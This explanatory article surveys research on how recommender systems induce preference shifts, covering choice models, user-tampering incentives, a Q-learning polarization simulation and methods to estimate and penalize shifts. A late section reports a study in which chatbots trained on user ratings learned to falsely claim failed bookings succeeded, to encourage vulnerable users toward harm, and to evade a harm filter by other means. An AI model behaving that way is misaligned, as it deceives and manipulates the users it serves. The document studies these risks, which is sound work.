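# Estimating and penalizing the preference shifts that recommender systems cause

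## Recommender systems and preferences that change

A recommender system is software that chooses, from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through, the few items a person will see next. YouTube uses one to suggest videos, Spotify to build playlists, and social networks to order the posts in a feed. *Like It or Not — Recommender Systems Lack a Coherent Normative Foundation* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes and disputes the usual justification for these systems, which is that they estimate what people prefer and then recommend it. This justification treats preferences as something users already have, but tastes and opinions change, partly because of what people see. Whoever picks a recommender therefore also picks some of the changes its users will go through, usually without meaning to. A change that the recommender causes is called an induced preference shift. A few methods try to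 predict these shifts before a system goes live and to train systems that avoid the unwanted ones.

### Policies, slates and engagement

A recommender's policy is the rule that takes a user's history (what the system has shown so far and what the user picked each time) and returns the next slate, the set of items on offer at that step. The user picks something, the history grows by one entry, and the policy produces another slate. Because people often pick nothing, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a Google paper by Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), adds an imaginary null item to every slate, so that ignoring everything counts as a choice.

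Designers need a metric for comparing slates, and they usually use engagement: clicks, likes, watch time or some blend of these. Twitter once published its blend, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called this the first such release by a major social media platform. For each tweet, learned models predict the probability of each possible reaction, and the formula multiplies each probability by a weight. The platform, now called X, has since replaced its hand-written rules with a neural network, but the aim is similar. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the network uses the user's past interactions to score posts, favouring those likely to earn a like and disfavouring those likely to earn a block.

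### Preferences as a hidden vector

Nobody can observe a preference directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), the central paper on the subject, represents a user's preferences at step $t$ as a hidden vector $u_t$, a list of numbers. Each item is a list $x$ of the same length. A user's engagement with an item is the dot product $u_t^\top x$, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

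Suppose the lists have two entries, one for politics and one for sport, and a user has $u = (1, 0.5)$. A political clip, $x = (1, 0)$, is worth 1 to this user. Match highlights, $(0, 1)$, are worth 0.5, and a cooking video, $(0, 0)$, is worth 0.

These values don't yet determine what the user clicks, because people do not reliably pick the thing they like best. A choice model fills the gap. The standard one is the conditional logit, which gives the probability of choosing item $x$ from slate $s$ as

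$$P(x \mid s, u) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u^\top x}}{\sum_{y \in s} e^{\beta\, u^\top y}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow preferences. At zero the user picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the user picks the favourite almost every time. (Carroll and colleagues call it a temperature, which can mislead, since in physics a higher temperature means more randomness and here it means less. Their version also has a factor for how common each item is in the slate, which drops out when each appears once.) For the three videos above, the formula gives:

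| $\beta$ | Political clip | Match highlights | Cooking video | Expected engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.93 |

The last column is the average value of the chosen item. The user likes the same things to the same degree in every row, and the slate never changes. Only how consistently the user acts on those likes differs, and the system gets more engagement from a more predictable user, rising from 0.50 to 0.93.

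The logit model came out of psychology and economics, and Ie and colleagues describe it as probably the most common model of how people choose from a set. It is still an assumption, because it can be derived only under particular conditions on the random part of each choice. There are also alternatives, such as cascade models, in which the user reads down a list and stops at the first item that appeals enough. Carroll and colleagues take the choice model as given because they see little hope of inferring preferences, or how they change, without an assumption of this kind.

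This literature also uses "preference" more loosely than the algebra suggests. In a footnote to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose defining a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, which includes emotions and habits. Carroll and colleagues list moods and beliefs separately from preferences, but their method infers $u_t$ from choices, and they concede that $u_t$ stands for whatever drives behaviour at that moment.

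This matters when judging whether a shift was bad. A reader might learn that a local candidate took bribes and stop clicking on the candidate's videos. The reader may still want the same things from politics and have only learned a new fact. In the model, $u$ has changed, just as it would have if a month of angry videos had soured the reader on politics altogether.

### Training for the next click or for the long run

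Reinforcement learning is a way of training a policy by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. For a recommender the action is a slate and the reward is engagement. The state is a summary of what the system knows about the user; Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a table of clicks by topic over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total of

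$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a click ten steps away is worth about a third of a click now.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives myopic training, in which only the immediate response counts. A value near one gives long-horizon training. The reasons for using a long horizon are mostly benign. For example, the system can show an unfamiliar genre today, even though the user will probably skip it, and use the response to make better suggestions next week. Myopic training does not reward this kind of exploration.

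In 2019, Ie and colleagues wrote that practical recommenders were still largely myopic. One obstacle to planning further ahead was the number of possible actions. A catalogue of only 100 items yields about nine billion ordered slates of five, too many for any system to try. Their solution, SlateQ, uses the choice model so that the system has to learn values only for single items. It assumes that the user consumes at most one item per slate and that only the consumed item affects what happens next. The long-run value of a slate is then the average of its items' long-run values, weighted by the probability that the user chooses each one. In a live experiment on YouTube, a recommender trained this way raised engagement significantly over the myopic one. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that Facebook had also begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems.

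### Russell's argument

The best-known of those worries comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A system rewarded for clicks can get them by learning what each person likes and supplying it. Russell argued that it can also get them by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that the algorithms turn people into "predictable clickers" by gradually modifying their preferences, and that people at the political extremes are apparently more predictable. Showing a user material slightly to one side of their current views for long enough would then lead to more clicks. An algorithm that keeps whatever gets clicks will keep doing this if it works, even if no engineer intended it. Kasirzadeh and Evans later named this behaviour user tampering.

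The table above lets us put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose the system can move the user from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 4$ by showing one unappealing slate, which earns 0.46 where the usual slate would earn 0.66. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an interaction that never ends, leaving the user alone is worth 6.6 in total, and making the user more predictable is worth 8.8. Long-horizon training therefore favours the change, while myopic training favours the usual slate because it earns more immediately.

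Those numbers are invented, so they don't measure how hard it is to change a real person's preferences. The incentive to change them follows almost directly from the setup, but it doesn't follow that platforms already act on it. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the incentive exists in principle but doubts that platforms act on it. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, so with present algorithms any gain from doing so would be obscured by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. A user who discovers a channel and then watches all of it has become more predictable without any change of taste.

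Russell's claims vary in strength. His book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes the same mechanism but says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

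### What an engagement score leaves out

Whatever the field evidence shows, the engagement objective has no term that compares a user's current preferences with earlier ones. In the model, engagement at step $t$ is $u_t^\top x_t$, the match between the chosen item and the user's preferences at that moment. If the user from the example drifts over a year from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0, 1)$, sport has displaced politics entirely, and match highlights now score 1, just as political clips did before. Carroll and colleagues call such metrics "preference-change-agnostic" because a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still perform well, so long as the user stayed engaged.

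The score is not neutral toward preference change, because it does not penalize the change itself and so long-horizon training favors changes that raise later engagement. It also gives no credit for changes for the better. If recommendations lead someone to love opera, the score registers this only as more or fewer clicks.

A separate, older complaint is that engagement mismeasures even what people want now. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that platforms infer what users want from their behaviour, although many users seem to regret the time they spend on them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported on a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest. Fixing this would be worthwhile, but even a perfect measure of how satisfied people are with today's slate, given today's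 preferences, would not account for how they came to have those preferences.

### From a warning to a method

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) described the incentive in January 2017, before Russell did. The paper models the software that fills a social network feed, which it calls a curator algorithm, as a reinforcement learner whose state includes an estimate of the user's mental state. In one example, a simple system shows an energy drink advertisement to a tired student just before exams. A more capable system might learn to sell more by choosing content that keeps the student awake at night. The paper compares this to a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner, which exploited a weakness in the game's design.

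They looked to regulators for remedies. They considered the European Union's data protection law, which requires meaningful information about automated decisions, formal guarantees on a system's behaviour and, as a stopgap, a partial firewall that would restrict the algorithm's feedback about how users respond. None of these remedies involves measuring a change in a user or penalizing the system for causing one.

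In August 2019, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Russell proposed in *Wired* that algorithms go through something like drug trials before release. The summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), says that because these algorithms can modify preferences, a public body should organize digital clinical trials before anyone releases them to billions of people.

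Carroll and colleagues turned this into a technical proposal. They first presented it in September 2021 as an extended abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The full paper, with Russell as a co-author, followed in 2022 at the machine learning conference ICML. In both versions, they reject the simplest fix, keeping recommenders myopic, because myopic systems can also push preferences in unwanted directions. They also object, in their abstract, to "artificially stifling" what a capable system can do.

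The proposal has three steps, which Carroll and colleagues called monitoring, quantifying and optimizing in their conference talk. Designers first estimate the shift by training a model on logs of past slates and choices, then running it forward under a policy not yet deployed to predict what users would come to prefer. The talk's example compares how far three different recommenders would move the same group of users between dry journalism and sensationalized news.

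Next, designers judge the shift. Carroll and colleagues ask them to name some paths of preference change that they trust, called safe shifts, and to flag any policy under which users' preferences move far from those paths. Designers therefore don't have to define which preference changes are good or bad. Finally, they penalize the shift by including the distance from the safe shifts in the training objective, so that a policy scores lower when it moves users away from them.

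The approach is deliberately cautious. No list of trusted paths will be complete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless changes, and presumably on some welcome ones. Because real preferences are hidden, the judging and penalizing steps in practice both have to rely on the model from the estimation step. If that model is wrong about how people change, the test can pass a harmful policy or fail a harmless one.

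## Why a long-horizon recommender can gain by changing its users

Russell argues that a recommendation changes the user, and that the changed user then clicks more. In a paper first released in 2021 and published in 2023, Kasirzadeh and Evans made this claim precise enough to check. They drew the recommendation problem as a causal diagram and looked for a path from recommendation to reward that passes through the user's mind. Then they trained a small recommender in simulation to see whether its policy would use that path.

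### Drawing an incentive

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A square node is a decision, a diamond is something the decision-maker wants to maximize, and a circle is any other relevant quantity. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the node where it starts can affect the node where it ends. An arrow into a square means that, when choosing, the decision-maker knows the value of the node where the arrow starts.

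*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has a reason to use the decision to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, and the lecturer would gladly reduce illness, but putting the lecture online has no effect on it.

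Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the lecturer's relation to attendance an instrumental control incentive. Their definition uses a thought experiment. Take a decision-maker who already follows the best policy. Hold everything fixed except one quantity $X$, and give $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. If the expected utility changes, the decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive on $X$:

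$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

Here $U$ is the utility, $o$ is what the decision-maker knows when choosing, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility after the swap. In the lecture example, this means keeping the lecture offline but giving it the attendance it would have had online, then checking whether the test scores change. If several policies are optimal, the inequality must hold for all of them.

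The diagram shows where such incentives are possible, without the need to run the thought experiment. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Their theorem covers problems with a single decision. A recommender makes thousands, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

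The theorem is about what a diagram allows. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, but the actual effect may be zero. A separate paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), states that a diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A chain of arrows from recommendations through the user to reward is a reason to measure whether an incentive exists and how strong it is.

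### Adding the user to the diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a diagram that leaves out the user. At step $x$ the system is in state $S_x$, a record of how recent recommendations fared, and chooses a recommendation $A_x$. Together these determine the next state $S_{x+1}$. The reward $R_x$ is computed by comparing the two states to see whether the user clicked. The recommendation therefore affects the reward only through the click record, as the designers intend.

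In their next example, Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. The system recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the first diagram predicts the same response from both to an article on federal politics, although Alice is much more likely to read it.

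Something outside the record therefore affects what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Evans add it as a hidden variable $\theta_x$, the user's interests at step $x$, which plays roughly the part of the vector $u_t$ in Carroll and colleagues' model. One new arrow runs from $\theta_x$ to $S_{x+1}$, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from $A_x$ to $\theta_{x+1}$, because what people read can change what interests them. They do not say how large the second effect is or which way it goes. With both arrows in place, the diagram contains this chain:

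$$A_x \rightarrow \theta_{x+1} \rightarrow S_{x+2} \rightarrow R_{x+1}$$

Suppose the system shows Alice an alarming article about a local election on Monday. The article makes her care more about the election, so on Tuesday she clicks on a follow-up, and the system counts the click as a reward. Monday's article can also lead to rewards later in the week, because the change in her interests can carry over to Wednesday and Thursday.

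The chain ends at $R_{x+1}$, the reward one step later, so a myopic system gains nothing from it. Changing the engagement measure does not stop a long-horizon system from gaining. Kasirzadeh and Evans redraw the diagram for a platform that also rewards the time a user spends on an article, and the chain through the user's interests remains.

### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering twice, once for what a system could learn and once for what it did learn.

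By the first definition, tampering is learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some step. This requires both the chain in the diagram and some achievable change in the user that would raise the expected reward. Training may or may not find a learnable strategy.

The second definition is about the finished policy. Let $\pi$ be the policy that training produced, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if there is at least one state $s$ in which

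$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$$

This definition covers many cases that few people would call tampering. Suppose a listener plays a recommended pop song with probability 0.5 and a recommended jazz track with probability 0.2, and each jazz recommendation raises the jazz probability by 0.1, up to 0.9. Over ten recommendations, pop alone earns 5 plays on average, and jazz alone earns 6.2. Long-horizon training would therefore favour jazz from the first step, but it would favour pop if tastes could not change. Because the two policies differ, the definition counts introducing this listener to jazz as exploiting user tampering.

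Replacing jazz with conspiracy videos would change neither the numbers nor the conclusion. The definition also covers a service that holds back a listener's favourite song to keep them from tiring of it, because the service could play the song every time if the listener never tired of anything.

The second definition misses other cases entirely. A video site might show angry clips because they get the most clicks today, and its users might become angrier over a year as a result. If the site would have shown the same clips to people whose tempers never changed, then $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree everywhere. No tampering has taken place under this definition, though the induced preference shift may be large.

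The definition also has a more technical problem. Training usually involves chance, so two runs of the same learning process can produce slightly different policies even when users cannot be changed. A difference in a single rare state is enough to satisfy the definition as written. Anyone applying it to a real system would need to compare averages over many runs and set some threshold.

So the second definition is best read as a question about why training selected a policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans's first definition adds a motive to an instrumental control incentive, and their second is closer to intention. Neither definition includes a judgement about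 whether the change is good for the user. The words "tampering" and "manipulation" suggest such a judgement, but it has to be made separately.

By contrast, Carroll and colleagues propose penalizing a shift regardless of the reason for it. Their penalty could therefore apply to the angry video site, and also to the jazz service if the designers had not counted a growing taste for jazz among the safe shifts.

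### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already studied a similar-looking problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward. In a grid world from Everitt and colleagues' reward tampering paper, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but its designers want only diamonds. One number sets how much a rock is worth and another how much a diamond is worth, and the agent can switch either number between $-1$ and $+1$ by standing on a particular tile. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both to $+1$ and then collect all the rocks and diamonds.

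They suggest that a social media algorithm would already be doing something like this if it influences users' emotions to get more likes, as Russell hypothesized. This seems natural, because whether a recommendation earns a reward depends on the user's response.

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule, such as a reward of 1 for each click, and a user's feelings can't alter it. The user is part of the environment, so when the user changes, the probability that a given recommendation leads to a click changes too. That probability belongs to the transition function, which determines how a state and an action lead to the next state. They therefore call user tampering a form of transition tampering.

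The label matters because the known remedies depend on it. In the grid world, it is reasonable to assume that the designers' wish for diamonds doesn't affect how rocks and diamonds move. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption uninformativeness, and according to Kasirzadeh and Evans, three of the four remedies they considered need it. In the first, the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function while planning for that function to change. In the second, the agent treats the designers' feedback as evidence about what they want. In the third, the agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some safe, fixed policy.

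A recommender cannot satisfy the assumption, because the user's interests, which are the hidden quantity, necessarily affect the clicks recorded in the next state. A designer could delete the click history from the state, but then the system could not learn what works. The reward tampering work also assumes that the correct target stays fixed whatever the agent does, but users' interests change.

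The fourth remedy, having the agent plan as though its present reward function will always apply, might transfer to recommenders. For content recommendation, Everitt and colleagues propose building a model of the user's preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks the model predicts, whatever the user actually does. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click. Designers might achieve this by training it on posts offered one at a time, so that the effect of earlier posts doesn't get into the predictions.

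Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a drawback of relying on the old model. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own and starts clicking on the occasional political article. The system will keep showing very few of them. To update the model safely, its designers would have to know which changes came from the user and which came from the recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll and colleagues with some progress on this problem but regard it as unsolved.

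### The simulation

To find out whether a learner would really use the chain, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a world in which doing so could pay. A recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for about 97% as much as the first. Five users make up the population, and each has a starting probability of clicking on a post from each source:

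| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The users can change in only one way. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the probability that this user clicks on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor $p$, which averages more than 1:

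$$\theta^{L}_{t+1} = \min(p\,\theta^{L}_t,\ 0.75)$$

The mirror image of this rule applies to right-wing users, and nothing moves the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The cap keeps users from ending up clicking on everything their own side posts. (Their main text sets it at 0.75, while the formula in their appendix has 1.0.)

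The recommender never sees these probabilities. Its state consists of six counts: how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

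Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The term with the maximum passes later rewards back to earlier choices. A post that almost nobody clicks can therefore get a high value if it tends to lead to states where clicks are common.

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user and recorded how often it chose each source at each step. With the two left-wing users, it went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses distinguished one kind of user from another. In the second quarter, it switched to mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click but which made them more partisan. For the second half, it recommended left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. The policy did the same with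 right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and showed the centrist mostly centrist posts.

The pattern also held for four users outside the training population. Two were more extreme than anyone in the table, and two were partisans with little interest in centrist posts.

The policy treats left and right symmetrically and leaves the centrist alone, a pattern that closely fits the polarization rule built into the experiment and is hard to explain as an accident of training. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover and use a way of changing people when one exists, without anyone telling it to. It does not show whether real people respond to opposing posts in this way, or how strongly, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarization as greatly simplified.

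The strategy increases total clicks only if the effect is strong enough. Suppose the system has already identified the strong left user. Thirty left-wing posts bring in 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post raises the user's appetite for left-wing posts by 10%, seven of them are enough to reach the cap, and the whole episode brings in about 18 clicks. If each raises it by 2%, the first right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click and adds back only 0.23 over the rest of the episode, so the best policy is not to shift the user's preferences. The published description includes only the condition that $p$ averages more than 1, which is compatible with either case.

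Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then recommends only the source that has done best. The baseline earned a similar total reward. They see this as a further reason for concern, because the algorithm learned to polarize users over several rounds of retraining when a simpler policy would have done about as well.

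The result could also mean that tampering was worth little in this environment, which would be more reassuring. Neither reading is well supported, because the baseline polarizes users too. About three of its ten random posts will come from the opposing side, and it then gains from the resulting polarization even though it was not designed to cause it. A cleaner comparison would follow the paper's second definition by training the same learner with $p$ fixed at 1, then testing both policies on users who can be polarized.

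They used simple Q-learning instead of the neural-network version common in industry partly because the simple version provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee applies when the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The six counts leave out some of that information, for the same reason that Alice's and Bob's records don't distinguish them. A click early in the episode is different evidence about the user from a click after several opposing posts, but the counts record both identically. So the learned policy may not have been the best one available, which could be part of why the baseline did about as well.

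### How far ahead platforms plan

This matters in practice only if platforms train for more than the next click. Ie and colleagues noted in 2019 that most platforms did not. By 2026, several large platforms had published live tests of longer-term training, though most used short horizons.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that documented real-world uses of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and language models. The best-known recommender among them is YouTube's, from 2019. It was one of several systems that nominated candidate videos for a separate ranking model, and it counted rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. Its most successful version raised watch time by 0.85% over the previous model. Rawat notes that the published tests never isolate the contribution of the sequential part, so the gain may have nothing to do with how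 the videos users watch now affect them later.

Facebook replaced an older system for deciding whether to send some notifications with one based on reinforcement learning, partly because the value of a notification often becomes clear only long after the decision. The online shop Taobao used reinforcement learning to promote new products. Its system tracked how each product performed over time and halved the weight of a reward with each day that passed, so its long-term planning concerned how products would perform much more than how shoppers would change.

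*RecoMind* (2025) reports a newer, larger trial on a video platform with 40 million users. The trial compared a policy trained over whole sessions with one that picks the best next item. The long-horizon policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of watches lasting at least ten seconds by 15.81%. These are big effects for a mature platform, though the policy plans only to the end of the session.

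*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a late 2024 test on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The company considers even a 0.02% change in retention highly significant at its scale.

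Pinterest also targets later behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking system that models whether users will return to a saved pin up to seven days later. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, the system raised the rate of clicks on revisited pins by about 1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) extends the approach to what users do after a recommendation, and reports significant gains in engagement and retention in three-to-four-week tests on the main feed.

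Whether a recommender can gain by changing its users depends on whether its reward comes after the change, not on whether the technique is called reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process*, a paper largely from Kuaishou, train for the long-horizon objective that worried Russell, but they test the method only in simulators built from public data. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to name the next item in a user's history. Their basic reward is 1 for the right item and 0 for any other, so the training has no long horizon. By contrast, a system that ranks items by a predicted visit next week can favour recommendations that change the user, even if nobody calls it reinforcement learning.

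So the incentive that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe exists in deployed systems, mostly over hours or days. That is long enough to affect someone's mood or start a binge, but it seems short for shifting their politics. However, the Kuaishou system is designed for longer relationships, and small effects could add up. Engagement figures can't show whether any of these systems gains by changing people, because retention would rise whether a platform had become better at serving its users' tastes or had shaped those tastes to suit its catalogue.

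### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is similar to a recommender that learns from their clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket always failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

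In another experiment, users described a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made some of them gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The Q-learning recommender did much the same when it sorted its users and then treated each group differently.

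In most of these cases, the model finds a weakness that the user already has. A third setting is the closest match to user tampering, because the model's message changes what the user does, and that change leads to a better rating later. Users in this setting were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. As in the political simulation, the researchers built in the effect themselves, and they call this setup unrealistic.

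Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to increase the harm much beyond the level reached with one or two steps.

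Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for flattery and toxicity on the trained models. The scores often barely changed, and did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

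## Learning a model of preference change from interaction logs

To estimate a preference shift before releasing a recommender, designers need a model of how people respond to what they see. Carroll and colleagues learn this model from logs of past slates and choices.

### Hand-written users and prompted users

Most earlier simulations used a rule for preference change that the researchers wrote themselves. Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on simulated users who had an interest between −1 and 1 in each of 20 topics. When a user consumed an item, their interest in its topic moved up or down at random, but was more likely to move in the direction it already leaned. A user with an interest of 0.5, for example, had a 75% chance of becoming more interested. Users also stayed longer when the items were good, so the recommender could benefit from steering them toward topics with better items. In this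 simulation, long-horizon training changed preferences in a way that many people would welcome.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, used a simpler rule, in which clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it by a fixed amount and ignoring it lowers that interest by the same amount. They proved that under rules of this kind, a user's interest in an item they keep seeing grows or falls without limit. This happens even if the system picks items at random, though more slowly. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) uses another rule, biased assimilation, under which repeatedly recommending one item can shift a user's preferences toward it.

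Simulations like these show what would happen if people's preferences changed according to an assumed rule. They don't show how a platform's own users change, and their conclusions depend heavily on the rule. Jiang and colleagues prove that runaway interests follow from their assumptions, so a platform can trust that result only as far as it trusts the assumptions. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that realistic models of users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, and instead designs artificial users to probe extreme cases. This is a sensible way to stress-test a recommender, but it doesn't predict how real users will change.

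A newer option is to simulate users with a language model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. For each shopper, a language model turns a real Amazon purchase history into a written profile. It then picks one item per cycle from a recommended list, and every few cycles it rewrites the profile based on its picks. This method doesn't require an equation for how tastes change, but the rule for that change comes from the prompt and the language model's training and isn't fitted to evidence.

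This may not produce realistic change. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked interests over three months and found an average drift rate of 0.63 in real users and 0.17 in the synthetic users of the LoCoMo dataset. The synthetic users also changed more abruptly. The comparison is indirect because LoCoMo simulates long-term memory, not responses to recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues specify only the choice model by hand and learn the rest from data. All the earlier work on preference shifts that they knew of assumed a complete rule for how preferences change, which they consider a much stronger assumption.

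### Tracking preferences when the rule is known

The method is easiest to understand by starting with the ideal case, in which the designer already knows how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe this case with a hidden Markov model, a standard tool that consists of a state nobody can observe directly, a rule for how that state changes from one step to the next, and a rule for how it produces observations.

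Here the hidden state is the user's internal state $z_t$. It includes the preferences $u_t$ and anything else that affects how the user will develop, such as what the user expects the feed to show next. The traces are the slate $s_t$ and the choice $x_t$, and the choice model connects them to the preferences. The preference dynamics are part of the rule of change:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

In this hidden Markov model, the chances of moving between states depend on the slate, so they vary over time instead of staying the same at every step as they do in an ordinary one. Statisticians call such a model non-homogeneous.

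With a known rule, tracking a user takes two operations. Filtering corrects the current belief in light of the user's latest choice:

$$P(z_t \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}) \propto P(x_t \mid s_t, u_t)\; P(z_t \mid s_{0:t-1}, x_{0:t-1})$$

The subscript $0{:}t$ means everything from step 0 to step $t$, and the symbol $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Prediction then carries the corrected belief one step into the future:

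$$P(z_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{z_t} P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)\; P(z_t \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

Suppose there are only two types of user. Politics fans get an engagement of 1 from a political clip and 0 from match highlights, and sports fans get the reverse. With $\beta = 1$ and a slate that contains one clip of each kind, a politics fan picks the political clip with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and a sports fan picks it with probability of about 0.27.

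The system initially assigns an 80% probability to a user being a politics fan, and the user picks the political clip. Filtering multiplies 0.8 by 0.73 and 0.2 by 0.27 and rescales, which raises the probability to 0.92. If seeing this slate also turns one politics fan in ten into a sports fan and leaves sports fans as they are, prediction then multiplies 0.92 by 0.9, which gives a probability of about 82% that the user will be a politics fan at the next step.

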